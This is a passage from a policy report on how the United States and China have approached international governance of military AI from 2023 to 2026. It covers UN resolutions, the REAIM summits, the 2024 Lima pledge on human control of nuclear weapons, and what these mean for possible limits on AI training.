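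Like the Declaration, the military passage covers research and development. But its request is milder than the call for "self-restraint" in China's 2021 position paper, and it leaves just as much to each government's judgement. China also attached no procedures for armed forces comparable to the Declaration's ten measures.

### The first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons

The two governments also voted differently at the UN, which China had said was the right place for work on military AI. On 1 November 2023, the day of Harris's announcement, the First Committee approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for it and China abstained. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists the votes against as Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. The full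 Assembly adopted the text in December as resolution 78/241.

The resolution set no limits on these weapons. It expressed concern that they could start an arms race, lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups. It stressed the urgent need to address these problems, and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and report on them. Even so, the committee took eleven votes on individual provisions before voting on the whole text.

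The American delegate said that some parts could be further refined, but that the Secretary-General's reports could make a useful contribution and that all member states' views should be considered. She added, however, that the United States would not support a parallel process or any other effort that undermined the central role of the CCW's expert group.

This condition mattered because pressure for a treaty was growing. In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026, and some governments wanted to move negotiations out of the CCW to avoid its consensus rule. The United States preferred to spell out existing law. In May 2023 it and six other states had proposed draft articles to the expert group. The articles were compiled from conclusions the group had already accepted, but the group still did not adopt them.

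China's reasons for abstaining are less clear. Other delegations raised two objections consistent with its earlier papers. Iran, which also abstained, complained that the text did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons. China had promoted its own narrow definition since 2018, and an undefined term could later cover weapons it considers acceptable. Russia argued that the CCW's expert group was the only suitable forum, and China had submitted its proposals to that group. If Russia's objection also influenced Beijing, the UN forums it preferred to Washington's Declaration were only those where it has a veto.

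Russia went further than China, voting against the resolution while China abstained. Its delegate opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using these weapons, which he said could be more effective than a human operator and make fewer errors. China's decision not to vote against the resolution is consistent with its professed support for some kind of treaty. Türkiye also abstained, although it endorsed the Declaration that same month, so the votes did not simply divide supporters of the American approach from its opponents.

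### Can existing policy become an international norm?

Critics described the Declaration as restated American policy, and they were largely right about its content. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* traces it to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and NATO's very similar ones. Steene and Jenks themselves derive the measure on bias from the Pentagon's principle of equity, and cite the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight in measure C. The United States could therefore endorse the text without changing much of its own policy.

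An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the US declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine a treaty. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, gave its response a milder title, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023).

Defenders reply that norms have to begin with something many states can already accept. Depp argued in an article summarised by his think tank, CNAS (2023), that broad wording is a strength for this purpose. Kahn defends the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. She argues that such steps worked during the Cold War because each dealt with a narrow part of the same problem and reinforced the others. Her examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow,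 the 1972 agreement to prevent incidents at sea, and the 1975 commitment to give notice of major troop movements.

Both superpowers took part in those examples, but neither China nor Russia has joined the Declaration. The steps in those examples were also specific enough for each side to notice when the other failed to comply. If Moscow moved a large force without notice, Western governments had a fair chance of finding out. An endorser of the Declaration that skimps on testing is unlikely to be caught, since only its own staff can audit its systems.

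Depp, who supports the Declaration, saw the problem too. He wrote in 2024 that talking only to governments that already agree does little to change behaviour and amounts to writing down an existing norm. Kahn had told a reporter in November 2023 that these were "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to", according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. That helps to explain how the list of endorsing countries grew from one to more than fifty, but it makes an endorsement poor evidence that a government would accept a rule it found burdensome.

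The defenders' case is stronger for countries with little military AI. A state without procedures for testing or legal review might adopt some because it had endorsed the Declaration, and the working groups were meant to help with that. Such countries could in time make careless development look disreputable. But this norm would be about care, and the Pentagon sees no conflict between care and rapid development. At The Hague, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed". Steene and Jenks explain "appropriate care" with a passage from the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which combines reducing risks with "enabling AI development at the pace the Department needs". A training limit would sometimes require the department to go more slowly than that pace.

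## 2024: the Seoul summit and the UN resolutions on military and civilian AI

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 and drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). South Korea hosted it with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The summit ended with a Blueprint for Action which, like the Hague Call to Action, is not legally binding. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not, although it had endorsed the Hague text nineteen months earlier.

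Daum counts 61 endorsing countries, while Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, gives about 60. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. China was among roughly 30 governments that sent representatives to Seoul but did not endorse the document.

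### What the Blueprint contains

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs on the effects of military AI on peace and security, on responsible practice and on future governance. It lists AI-enabled weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as applications that may deserve particular attention. It also lists practical tools, such as legal reviews, testing protocols, national oversight and training for personnel. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the previous summit had been more about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now "getting more towards action", as Swissinfo reported. South Korean officials said that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as the US-led Political Declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

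Endorsing states promise very little, however. They "commit" three times, to further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. Elsewhere the verbs are weaker, as when governments "encourage" legal reviews or "stress the importance" of national strategies. The text uses "must" only where it calls for compliance with the law.

A few of the Blueprint's provisions concern how developers build military AI. One principle requires "appropriate human involvement" during development as well as deployment and use. Read strictly, this would stop a defence laboratory from letting AI systems design and train their successors unsupervised. But the Blueprint does not define "appropriate", and a well-staffed laboratory could meet the requirement while training a model of any size. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, named data governance, legal reviews and the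 nuclear clause as the Blueprint's three most important points (RSIS, 2025). Rules on collecting and storing data would affect training, but the Blueprint only acknowledges that states need to discuss such rules further.

Paragraph 12 is more relevant to training limits, because in it endorsers stress that efforts on responsible military AI "do not hamper the efforts on research, development, experimentation and innovation". A training limit would deliberately hamper development. The guiding principles that both powers accepted in 2019 protected only peaceful uses of autonomous technology, but paragraph 12 has no such restriction, so it protects military research too. It might be a condition on future measures or only an assurance that responsibility and research are compatible. Either way, it does not commit endorsers to reject limits, but an American official who wanted to reject one could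 cite it. China did not endorse this paragraph, though it had voiced a similar concern in 2018, when it opposed any outcome that might impede AI development.

### The nuclear clause returns

The Blueprint also restored the clause on nuclear weapons that American diplomats had dropped from the Political Declaration. Paragraph 5 says it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This wording closely follows the February 2023 draft of the Declaration. The paragraph adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", presumably to reassure the governments that, in Depp's account, had feared that rules on nuclear launches would legitimise the weapons.

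Like that draft, the clause covers warnings as well as the launch order. If a country used AI to decide whether a flash on a satellite image was a missile launch, its officers would have to stay involved in producing the warning, even if only the president could order retaliation. The clause does not specify whether someone must check every alert or only supervise the system. It would not limit how much computation engineers could use to train the software.

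The clause repeated a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022, but dozens of countries without nuclear weapons now supported it for the first time.

### China gave no reason for staying out

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about the summit the day after it closed (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and had set out its principles of AI governance: a prudent and responsible attitude, developing AI for good, putting people first, agile governance and multilateralism. She said China would "remain open and constructive", and did not mention the Blueprint.

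In *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the state media outlet Global Times accused Reuters and others of having "hyped" China's absence from the list of endorsers, but did not explain the absence. It reported that Ma Shengkun, the arms control official who led China's delegation in Seoul, had asked all countries, especially the major powers, to respect the security concerns of others, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race. Ma also recommended risk assessment, personnel training and "graded and specialized management", which probably means stricter rules for riskier systems.

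Most of this is in the Blueprint too, so its general principles are unlikely to have deterred China. The nuclear clause is a more plausible obstacle, but two months later Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so he accepted the basic principle. China may still have disliked the wider wording about "informing" decisions, or making the commitment at a summit of this kind. Another possible obstacle is paragraph 19, which lists the Political Declaration among the initiatives that endorsers acknowledge. China had declined to join the Declaration, so it had some reason not to endorse a similar text that credited the Declaration. These explanations are guesses from the wording, and Beijing has confirmed none of them.

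### The first resolution on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the two summits, took the issue of military AI to the UN that autumn. Their draft had more than 60 co-sponsors, and the First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists North Korea and Russia as opposed, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria as abstaining. The United States and China are in neither group, so they almost certainly voted in favour, unless they did not vote. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting summary. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI.

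Russia, Iran and Israel asked for votes, and the committee voted separately on 13 paragraphs. The two that affirm that international law applies to military AI drew the most abstentions, 14 and 15. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) shows that eight delegations explained their votes. The United States and China did not, so it seems that neither had reservations it wanted to put on record.

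The UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) covers the whole life cycle of military AI, listing eleven stages from "pre-design" through development and testing to decommissioning. Training a model for the armed forces falls within these stages. But the Assembly only affirms that international law applies to "matters governed by it" at each stage, and no treaty governs how large a model may be. The Assembly also encourages states to assess the implications, hold exchanges and help developing countries, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons.

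A defence ministry could comply with all of this without changing any of its programmes. The resolution also does not define "the military domain", so it is unclear whether the term covers a civilian intelligence agency that trains its own models.

China apparently supported this text, although two months earlier it had declined to endorse the Blueprint, which came from the same two governments and shared much of the language on arms races, miscalculation and human judgement. The forum may explain the difference, since China had said in 2023 that the UN was the right place for this work. But the sponsors also left out the Blueprint's nuclear clause and its reference to the Political Declaration, so the change of forum, these omissions or both could explain China's support.

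### The second resolution on autonomous weapons

The two powers voted differently on autonomous weapons, as they had in 2023. Austria proposed a new resolution with 27 co-sponsors, and the First Committee approved it on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/62 on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for it and China abstained, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

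The United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* summarises the text, in which the Assembly repeats its concern about an arms race and affirms that humanitarian, human rights and criminal law apply to these weapons. The Assembly adds that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a rule that every army already has to follow and that does not restrict development.

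Both governments explained their votes on this draft, with the United States speaking for a group of states. China had already stated its general position to the First Committee in October. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that relevant weapons should stay under human control and that the CCW was "the most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons. China's preference for the CCW is a likely motive for its abstention on a General Assembly text, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States had insisted on the CCW's central role in 2023 and still voted yes.

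China's position on a treaty became more cautious. In 2018 its delegation wanted to negotiate and conclude a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. By October 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", a condition that a government can use to postpone a treaty indefinitely without opposing it.

Several American allies abstained with China, including the NATO members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Türkiye. Israel and Ukraine also abstained. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) notes that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. For countries close to Russia, an obvious motive for abstaining is to keep the option of using autonomous weapons. Ukraine, which was already fielding AI-enabled drones, had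 endorsed the Seoul Blueprint only weeks before it abstained. Its government evidently saw no conflict between endorsing general principles of responsible use and declining to support a text aimed at a particular kind of weapon.

### Civilian resolutions that leave out military AI

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, after adopting several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

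In 2024, the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution that applies only to non-military AI. The Assembly adopted the American one, resolution 78/265, without a vote on 21 March. It had more than 120 co-sponsors, and UN News called it a landmark (*General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The Assembly adopted the Chinese one, resolution 78/311, in July, also without a vote. It concerns capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. In September, China announced an action plan on the same subject at a meeting it held jointly with Zambia (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on September 26, 2024*, 2024).

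In November 2026, the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance that still made the same exclusion. The state-owned outlet Sputnik, in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), reported that the draft "explicitly excludes military applications". According to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ*, which relays a report by the news agency TASS, the draft stresses the UN's role as a place to discuss AI in the "non-military sphere", and China, India and Brazil were among the states in favour.

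The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had started. In EconoTimes' account, none of the critics objected to leaving out military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

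| Text | Lead sponsor | Scope | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Non-military AI | Sponsor | Joined the consensus |
| 78/311, July 2024 | China | Non-military AI, capacity-building | Joined the consensus | Sponsor |
| 79/62, December 2024 | Austria | Autonomous weapons | Yes | Abstained |
| 79/239, December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea | Military AI | Neither opposed nor abstained in committee | Neither opposed nor abstained in committee |
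| Second Committee draft, November 2026 | Russia | Non-military AI | Objected | Yes |

### A refusal or a division of labour?

The United States, China and Russia each led a text on civilian AI that excluded their armed forces, while smaller powers drafted the two resolutions on military uses. This is some evidence that the major powers may be refusing to let anyone limit their military AI.

The exclusions in the 2024 resolutions are better explained by a division of labour. Just as military AI was left out elsewhere, resolution 79/239 from the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Delegations forced separate votes on 13 other paragraphs, but none requested one on the paragraph containing these words. Leaving out military AI does not prove that states would reject limits on it, any more than leaving out civilian AI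 proves that companies would reject limits on theirs.

These civilian resolutions also do not bind states or cap the training of models, so excluding the armed forces did not spare them any obligation. An exclusion would be much better evidence of refusal to accept limits on military AI if a government had insisted on exempting its defence ministry from a burdensome rule.

Sponsors may have left out military questions simply to reach consensus. Russia, North Korea and others vote against texts that address those questions, so a resolution that omits them has a better chance of being adopted without a vote. This worked for the United States and China in 2024, but not for Russia in 2026.

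The timing fits a division of labour less well. When the United States and China confined their resolutions to civilian AI, the Assembly had a resolution on autonomous weapons, but it did not adopt one on the rest of military AI until December 2024. The United States then voted against successors to the military resolutions in 2025 and 2026. A government that keeps military AI out of civilian texts and also opposes the military ones supports no UN text on the subject. The division of labour therefore explains American policy less convincingly since 2025 than it did in 2024.

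Separating civilian from military AI would complicate a training limit even if states did so in good faith. If a company trains a model for commercial customers and later sells it to a defence ministry, the model is civilian during training. Resolution 79/239 arguably covers it after the sale, because it lists procurement as one of the stages, but by then the training is over. If diplomats negotiated a cap in a civilian forum and included the usual exclusion for military AI, they would need a second cap from a disarmament forum, and states could reject that one. Inspectors would also have to establish which rules applied to a given data centre, and a government that wanted to keep them out could declare the work there military.

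## November 2024: the agreement that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The General Assembly was still working on its drafts on military AI, and Biden had two months left in office. The agreement was bilateral, whereas the earlier texts on military AI that both governments had accepted came from large groups of states.

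### How the proposal reached Lima

The proposal dates back to at least April 2021, when a commission on AI and national security, created by Congress, advised the US government to "clearly and publicly affirm" its existing policy that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI, quotes this advice and describes what the governments did afterwards.

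The United States had already committed to human control in August 2022, in the paper with Britain and France on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. That October, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy, extended the commitment to decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

China took longer to agree. Just before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Instead, they agreed only that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said publicly that the United States would welcome a statement by China and Russia matching the American, British and French one.

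American and Chinese officials held the AI talks in Geneva later that month but produced no joint statement or concrete result. According to Saalman, the Americans reportedly wanted to discuss how to manage competition responsibly, while the Chinese wanted fewer US restrictions on advanced technology and more joint research. In July China suspended separate consultations on nuclear arms control to protest US arms sales to Taiwan. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) says the Lima agreement came after "months of reported resistance", presumably from Beijing.

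China is unlikely to have objected to the principle, because it had called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" since 2021. It may have wanted something in return, such as looser export controls, or been reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States, which has several times as many warheads.

### What each government published

The two governments published separate accounts, called readouts, rather than a joint text. China's foreign ministry followed its main readout with a spokesperson's overview about three and a half hours later. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with two documents from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

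| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need" to maintain it | The presidents "stressed the need" to maintain it | The presidents "affirmed the need" to maintain it |
| Risks and safety of AI in general | Address the risks and improve safety | Nothing | Deal with the risks and make AI safer |
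| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Consider the risks seriously and adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing it |
| US technology restrictions | The United States will keep its technology from undermining national security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment" | Countries should not "overstretch" national security to contain others | The same, in a passage on US "suppression" of China's technology |

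The nuclear wording is almost identical in all three versions, which suggests that officials negotiated it in advance. In each, the presidents spoke of a need to "maintain" human control, so both governments treated it as already existing. American drafters use "will" for political commitments, but neither government wrote that it "will" keep humans in control.

The nuclear clause itself does not mention AI, but the context implies it, because the clause follows sentences about AI in all three accounts. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made this explicit by adding the words "instead of AI". The Mandarin readout, carried by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, is slightly ambiguous because it could also mean keeping to the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The ministry's English translation presumably gives the intended sense.

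The sentence on military AI is the closest the presidents came in Lima to addressing how AI models are built. Its phrase "prudent and responsible" is Chinese diplomatic language. China used it in its 2021 position paper and in Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, so the White House seems to have accepted Beijing's wording. That was easy to accept because the sentence leaves each government to decide what prudence requires. China left the sentence out of both the Mandarin and English versions of its main readout. A Chinese spokesperson confirmed the sentence the same day, so the omission does not show that Beijing rejected it, but Beijing evidently considered it less important than the nuclear clause.

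The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the White House readout largely mirrored the one from Woodside, with the nuclear clause the only notable development. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (transcript, American Presidency Project). He called the statement an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk (*Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, The Public's Radio, 2024).

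### Which steps the pledge covers

A nuclear decision involves many people and machines before and after a leader gives the order. The table shows the sequence for a country that believes it is under attack.

| Step | What happens | Must a human control it under the Lima wording? | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight | No | Filter and combine the data |
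| Warning | A system or its crew reports a possible attack | No | Raise the alarm |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, who launched it and what it will hit | Probably not | Estimate the probability and identify the attacker |
| Options | Commanders present the leader with possible responses | Probably not | Draft the options, predict their effects and recommend one |
| Order | The leader chooses, and proves his or her identity | Yes | Nothing beyond advice |
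| Launch | Crews check that the order is genuine and fire | Unclear | Pass on the order, or carry it out |

In the United States, the president alone can give the order to use nuclear weapons. In China, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, has that authority. Saalman cites a study for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute that concludes the order would most likely go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. The Lima wording fits both systems because it does not specify which humans decide or how many.

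A broad reading of "control" would extend the pledge to the steps that lead up to a decision. If officials showed a leader only one option, chosen by software, and allowed thirty seconds to approve it, it would be hard to argue that a human controlled the decision. But neither government has publicly endorsed this reading, and each can adopt whichever reading suits it.

The 2022 American policy goes further than the Lima agreement because it also requires human involvement in the launch and in at least some of the warning and assessment. The Seoul Blueprint contains similar language. In Lima, the United States therefore accepted a weaker text than its own policy, and China accepted the principle without the words "informing and executing".

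If a country uses nuclear weapons first, it may have no incoming missile to detect, and its leader relies instead on intelligence about what an enemy is planning. AI could shape that intelligence for weeks before anyone considers an order, and the Lima wording does not apply to this either.

### A president acting on a machine's warning

The Lima pledge requires a human to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president's launch order would satisfy it even if everything the president knew about the attack came from an AI warning system. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If the system reported with high confidence that missiles were on their way, officers would use part of that time to assess the report and reach the president, who would then have perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the missiles landed.

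High confidence can also mislead. As an invented example, suppose the system detects 99.9% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000 (about once in 27 years), and that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. Over a million days, the system would report about one real attack and 100 false ones. An alarm on an ordinary day would therefore have only about a 1% chance of being real, even though the system is right on 99.99% of days.

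Armed forces try to solve this problem by checking one type of sensor against another. If a radar works independently of the satellites and wrongly shows missiles one time in 1,000, it would confirm the one real attack and, on average, 0.1 of the 100 false alarms. The chance that a confirmed attack is real rises to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91%. But this works only if the sensors' errors are independent. If the same AI model processes the data from both, one flaw in the model can produce both reports. In the worst case, the radar data would appear to confirm all 100 false alarms, and the chance that an attack was real would still be 1% while the president believed that two sensors agreed.

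Developers cannot test such a model on real examples, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. They would have to rely on simulations and missile tests, and the simulations might leave out unusual events.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Petrov worked at the warning and assessment steps and had no authority to order a launch. A government could replace someone in his position with software and still keep the Lima pledge.

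A president can still choose to wait. Waiting is easier for a country whose submarines or mobile missiles would survive a first strike, since it can retaliate after the attack is confirmed. China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first should also reduce the pressure to act on a warning alone. But in a November 2025 white paper, China listed strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is building, and a force that can react within minutes gives its leaders the same problem the American president has.

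### Why the two governments could agree

The pledge did not require either government to change its practice or cancel a programme. The commission reported in 2021 that American policy already reserved the launch decision for humans. China's command system is highly centralized, so its leaders have even less reason to delegate the decision to software or to other people. Saalman found many possible uses of AI in both countries' nuclear forces, but none in which AI orders a launch.

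The pledge also did not require inspections. Leaders normally want to keep the power to order a nuclear strike for themselves, so each government could expect the other to comply out of self-interest. The exception is a government that fears an attack will kill its leaders, which may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, which could send launch orders after the leadership was dead, though duty officers reportedly remained part of it. If China or the United States secretly automated such a system completely, the other would probably not find out.

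The agreement was also easier to reach because only two governments were negotiating. The US-led Political Declaration had apparently lost its clause on nuclear weapons because countries without them objected, and those countries had no say in Lima.

China resisted the pledge for months. One possible reason is that Beijing saw any agreement on AI with Washington as something to trade, even one that required it to give up nothing. If so, China would presumably demand much more in return for a limit on training, which would affect real programmes and require it to open data centres to some form of checking.

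### Congress supported the principle but did not ban anything

A month after Lima, Congress included the principle in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual law on defence policy. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the agreement between Biden and Xi.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. In the first, a "sense of Congress", legislators give their opinion that AI could help secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, improve planning and model how weapons work, but must not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The second is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle of "requiring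 positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

The American provision covers part of what the presidents left unclear in Lima, where they addressed the decision to use nuclear weapons but not its execution. Under the provision, people should still have to act after the order is given. But Congress used the word "should" and attached no prohibition, reporting requirement or penalty.

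Some members of Congress had wanted a considerably stronger limit than the 2024 provision. Bills introduced in the House and Senate in spring 2023 would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". Officials can't waive a legal ban on funding on their own authority. Congress did not pass the bills.

In the provision, legislators only called AI in early-warning networks an opportunity. They neither approved its use nor guaranteed that humans would give the final authorisation. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the provision, makes stronger claims. It says that the provision "allows" AI in early warning and ensures that humans give the final authorisation. It also calls the provision the first US policy on AI in nuclear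 command systems, although the Pentagon already had such a policy in 2022.

### Agreement on control, and more AI in nuclear forces

Both governments support human control, but their shared wording reveals little about either country's forces. In a survey published in February 2026, Saalman finds it hard to tell at which stage the control would apply, because the two governments disclose such different amounts about their nuclear command systems. The United States publishes detailed documents on who does what, while most information on China's system comes from outside the government.

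The United States has maintained the commitment, at least in public. In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". He also said that his command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, would use AI to speed up human decisions. The administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is uncertain whether the 2022 policy still applies, although nobody has explicitly revoked it.

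China's position has become less specific. Its November 2025 white paper returned to calling for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman sees this as a continuing lack of clarity. However, the general phrase does not contradict the pledge, since nuclear weapons are surely relevant, and there is some reason to use broad terms in a paper that covers all military AI. Saalman also writes, incorrectly, that Beijing did not endorse the 2023 Call to Action at The Hague. Accounts from the time list it among the endorsers.

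Both countries are meanwhile bringing more AI into or near their nuclear forces. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at US national laboratories would use its models for work that includes nuclear security. It also said it would help install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where the United States designs nuclear weapons. CASIC, a large state-owned Chinese missile maker, began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. Much of Saalman's evidence is less direct. For many of the missiles and bombers on her list, she infers from their functions that AI would be useful or may already be present, so the list is a better guide to where AI could be used than to how many systems already have it.

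SIPRI (2025) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI, partly to make decisions faster. Faster analysis could give a leader more time to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect quicker decisions, especially if the other side is speeding up too.

Weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads make the human role harder to define. American officials use "human control" for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones. A B-52 bomber can carry either kind, so the standard for the same aircraft would depend on what it is carrying, which an adversary cannot see on radar.

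### Is the pledge arms control?

The agreement counts as arms control on a broad definition. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin included all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. The presidents addressed a way war might start by accident, and each told the other what his country regards as unacceptable. If an official in either country later proposed automating launch decisions, opponents could cite their president's promise. Similar statements have also preceded treaties. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles.

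Most negotiators use a narrower definition of arms control, under which an agreement must limit weapons and let each side check the other's compliance. The New START treaty, for instance, capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each and provided for inspections. The Lima pledge limits no weapon, has no legal force and gives neither side a way to detect a violation. It is better described as a confidence-building measure, though a weak one.

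The pledge also leaves out the uses of AI that worry nuclear strategists in both countries. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, warned that AI could help the United States find and track mobile missile launchers, and so weaken China's and Russia's ability to retaliate. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, raised a similar concern about American missile submarines. Either government could build such systems while keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions. If the systems worked, they would give a leader in a crisis more reason to launch early.

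Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The subject came up again in the General Assembly's resolution 80/23 on nuclear command systems and in a 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) called for new restraints as AI entered the nuclear field.

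The United States and China reached the Lima agreement even though nuclear command systems are among the most secret that either country has, so secrecy alone does not rule out an agreement. But neither president had to reveal anything about those systems. Inspectors checking a limit on AI training would need at least an estimate of how much computing a defence programme uses, and possibly access to the building where the computing is done.

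## 2025 and 2026: US votes against UN texts, and a summit document neither power endorsed

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI, and the United States voted against all of them. A year earlier it had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. It had also voted then for the Assembly's first resolution on military AI in general, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The United Nations' press summary of the 2025 meeting, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, does not list China among the opponents of any of the three.

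### A three-day meeting on military AI

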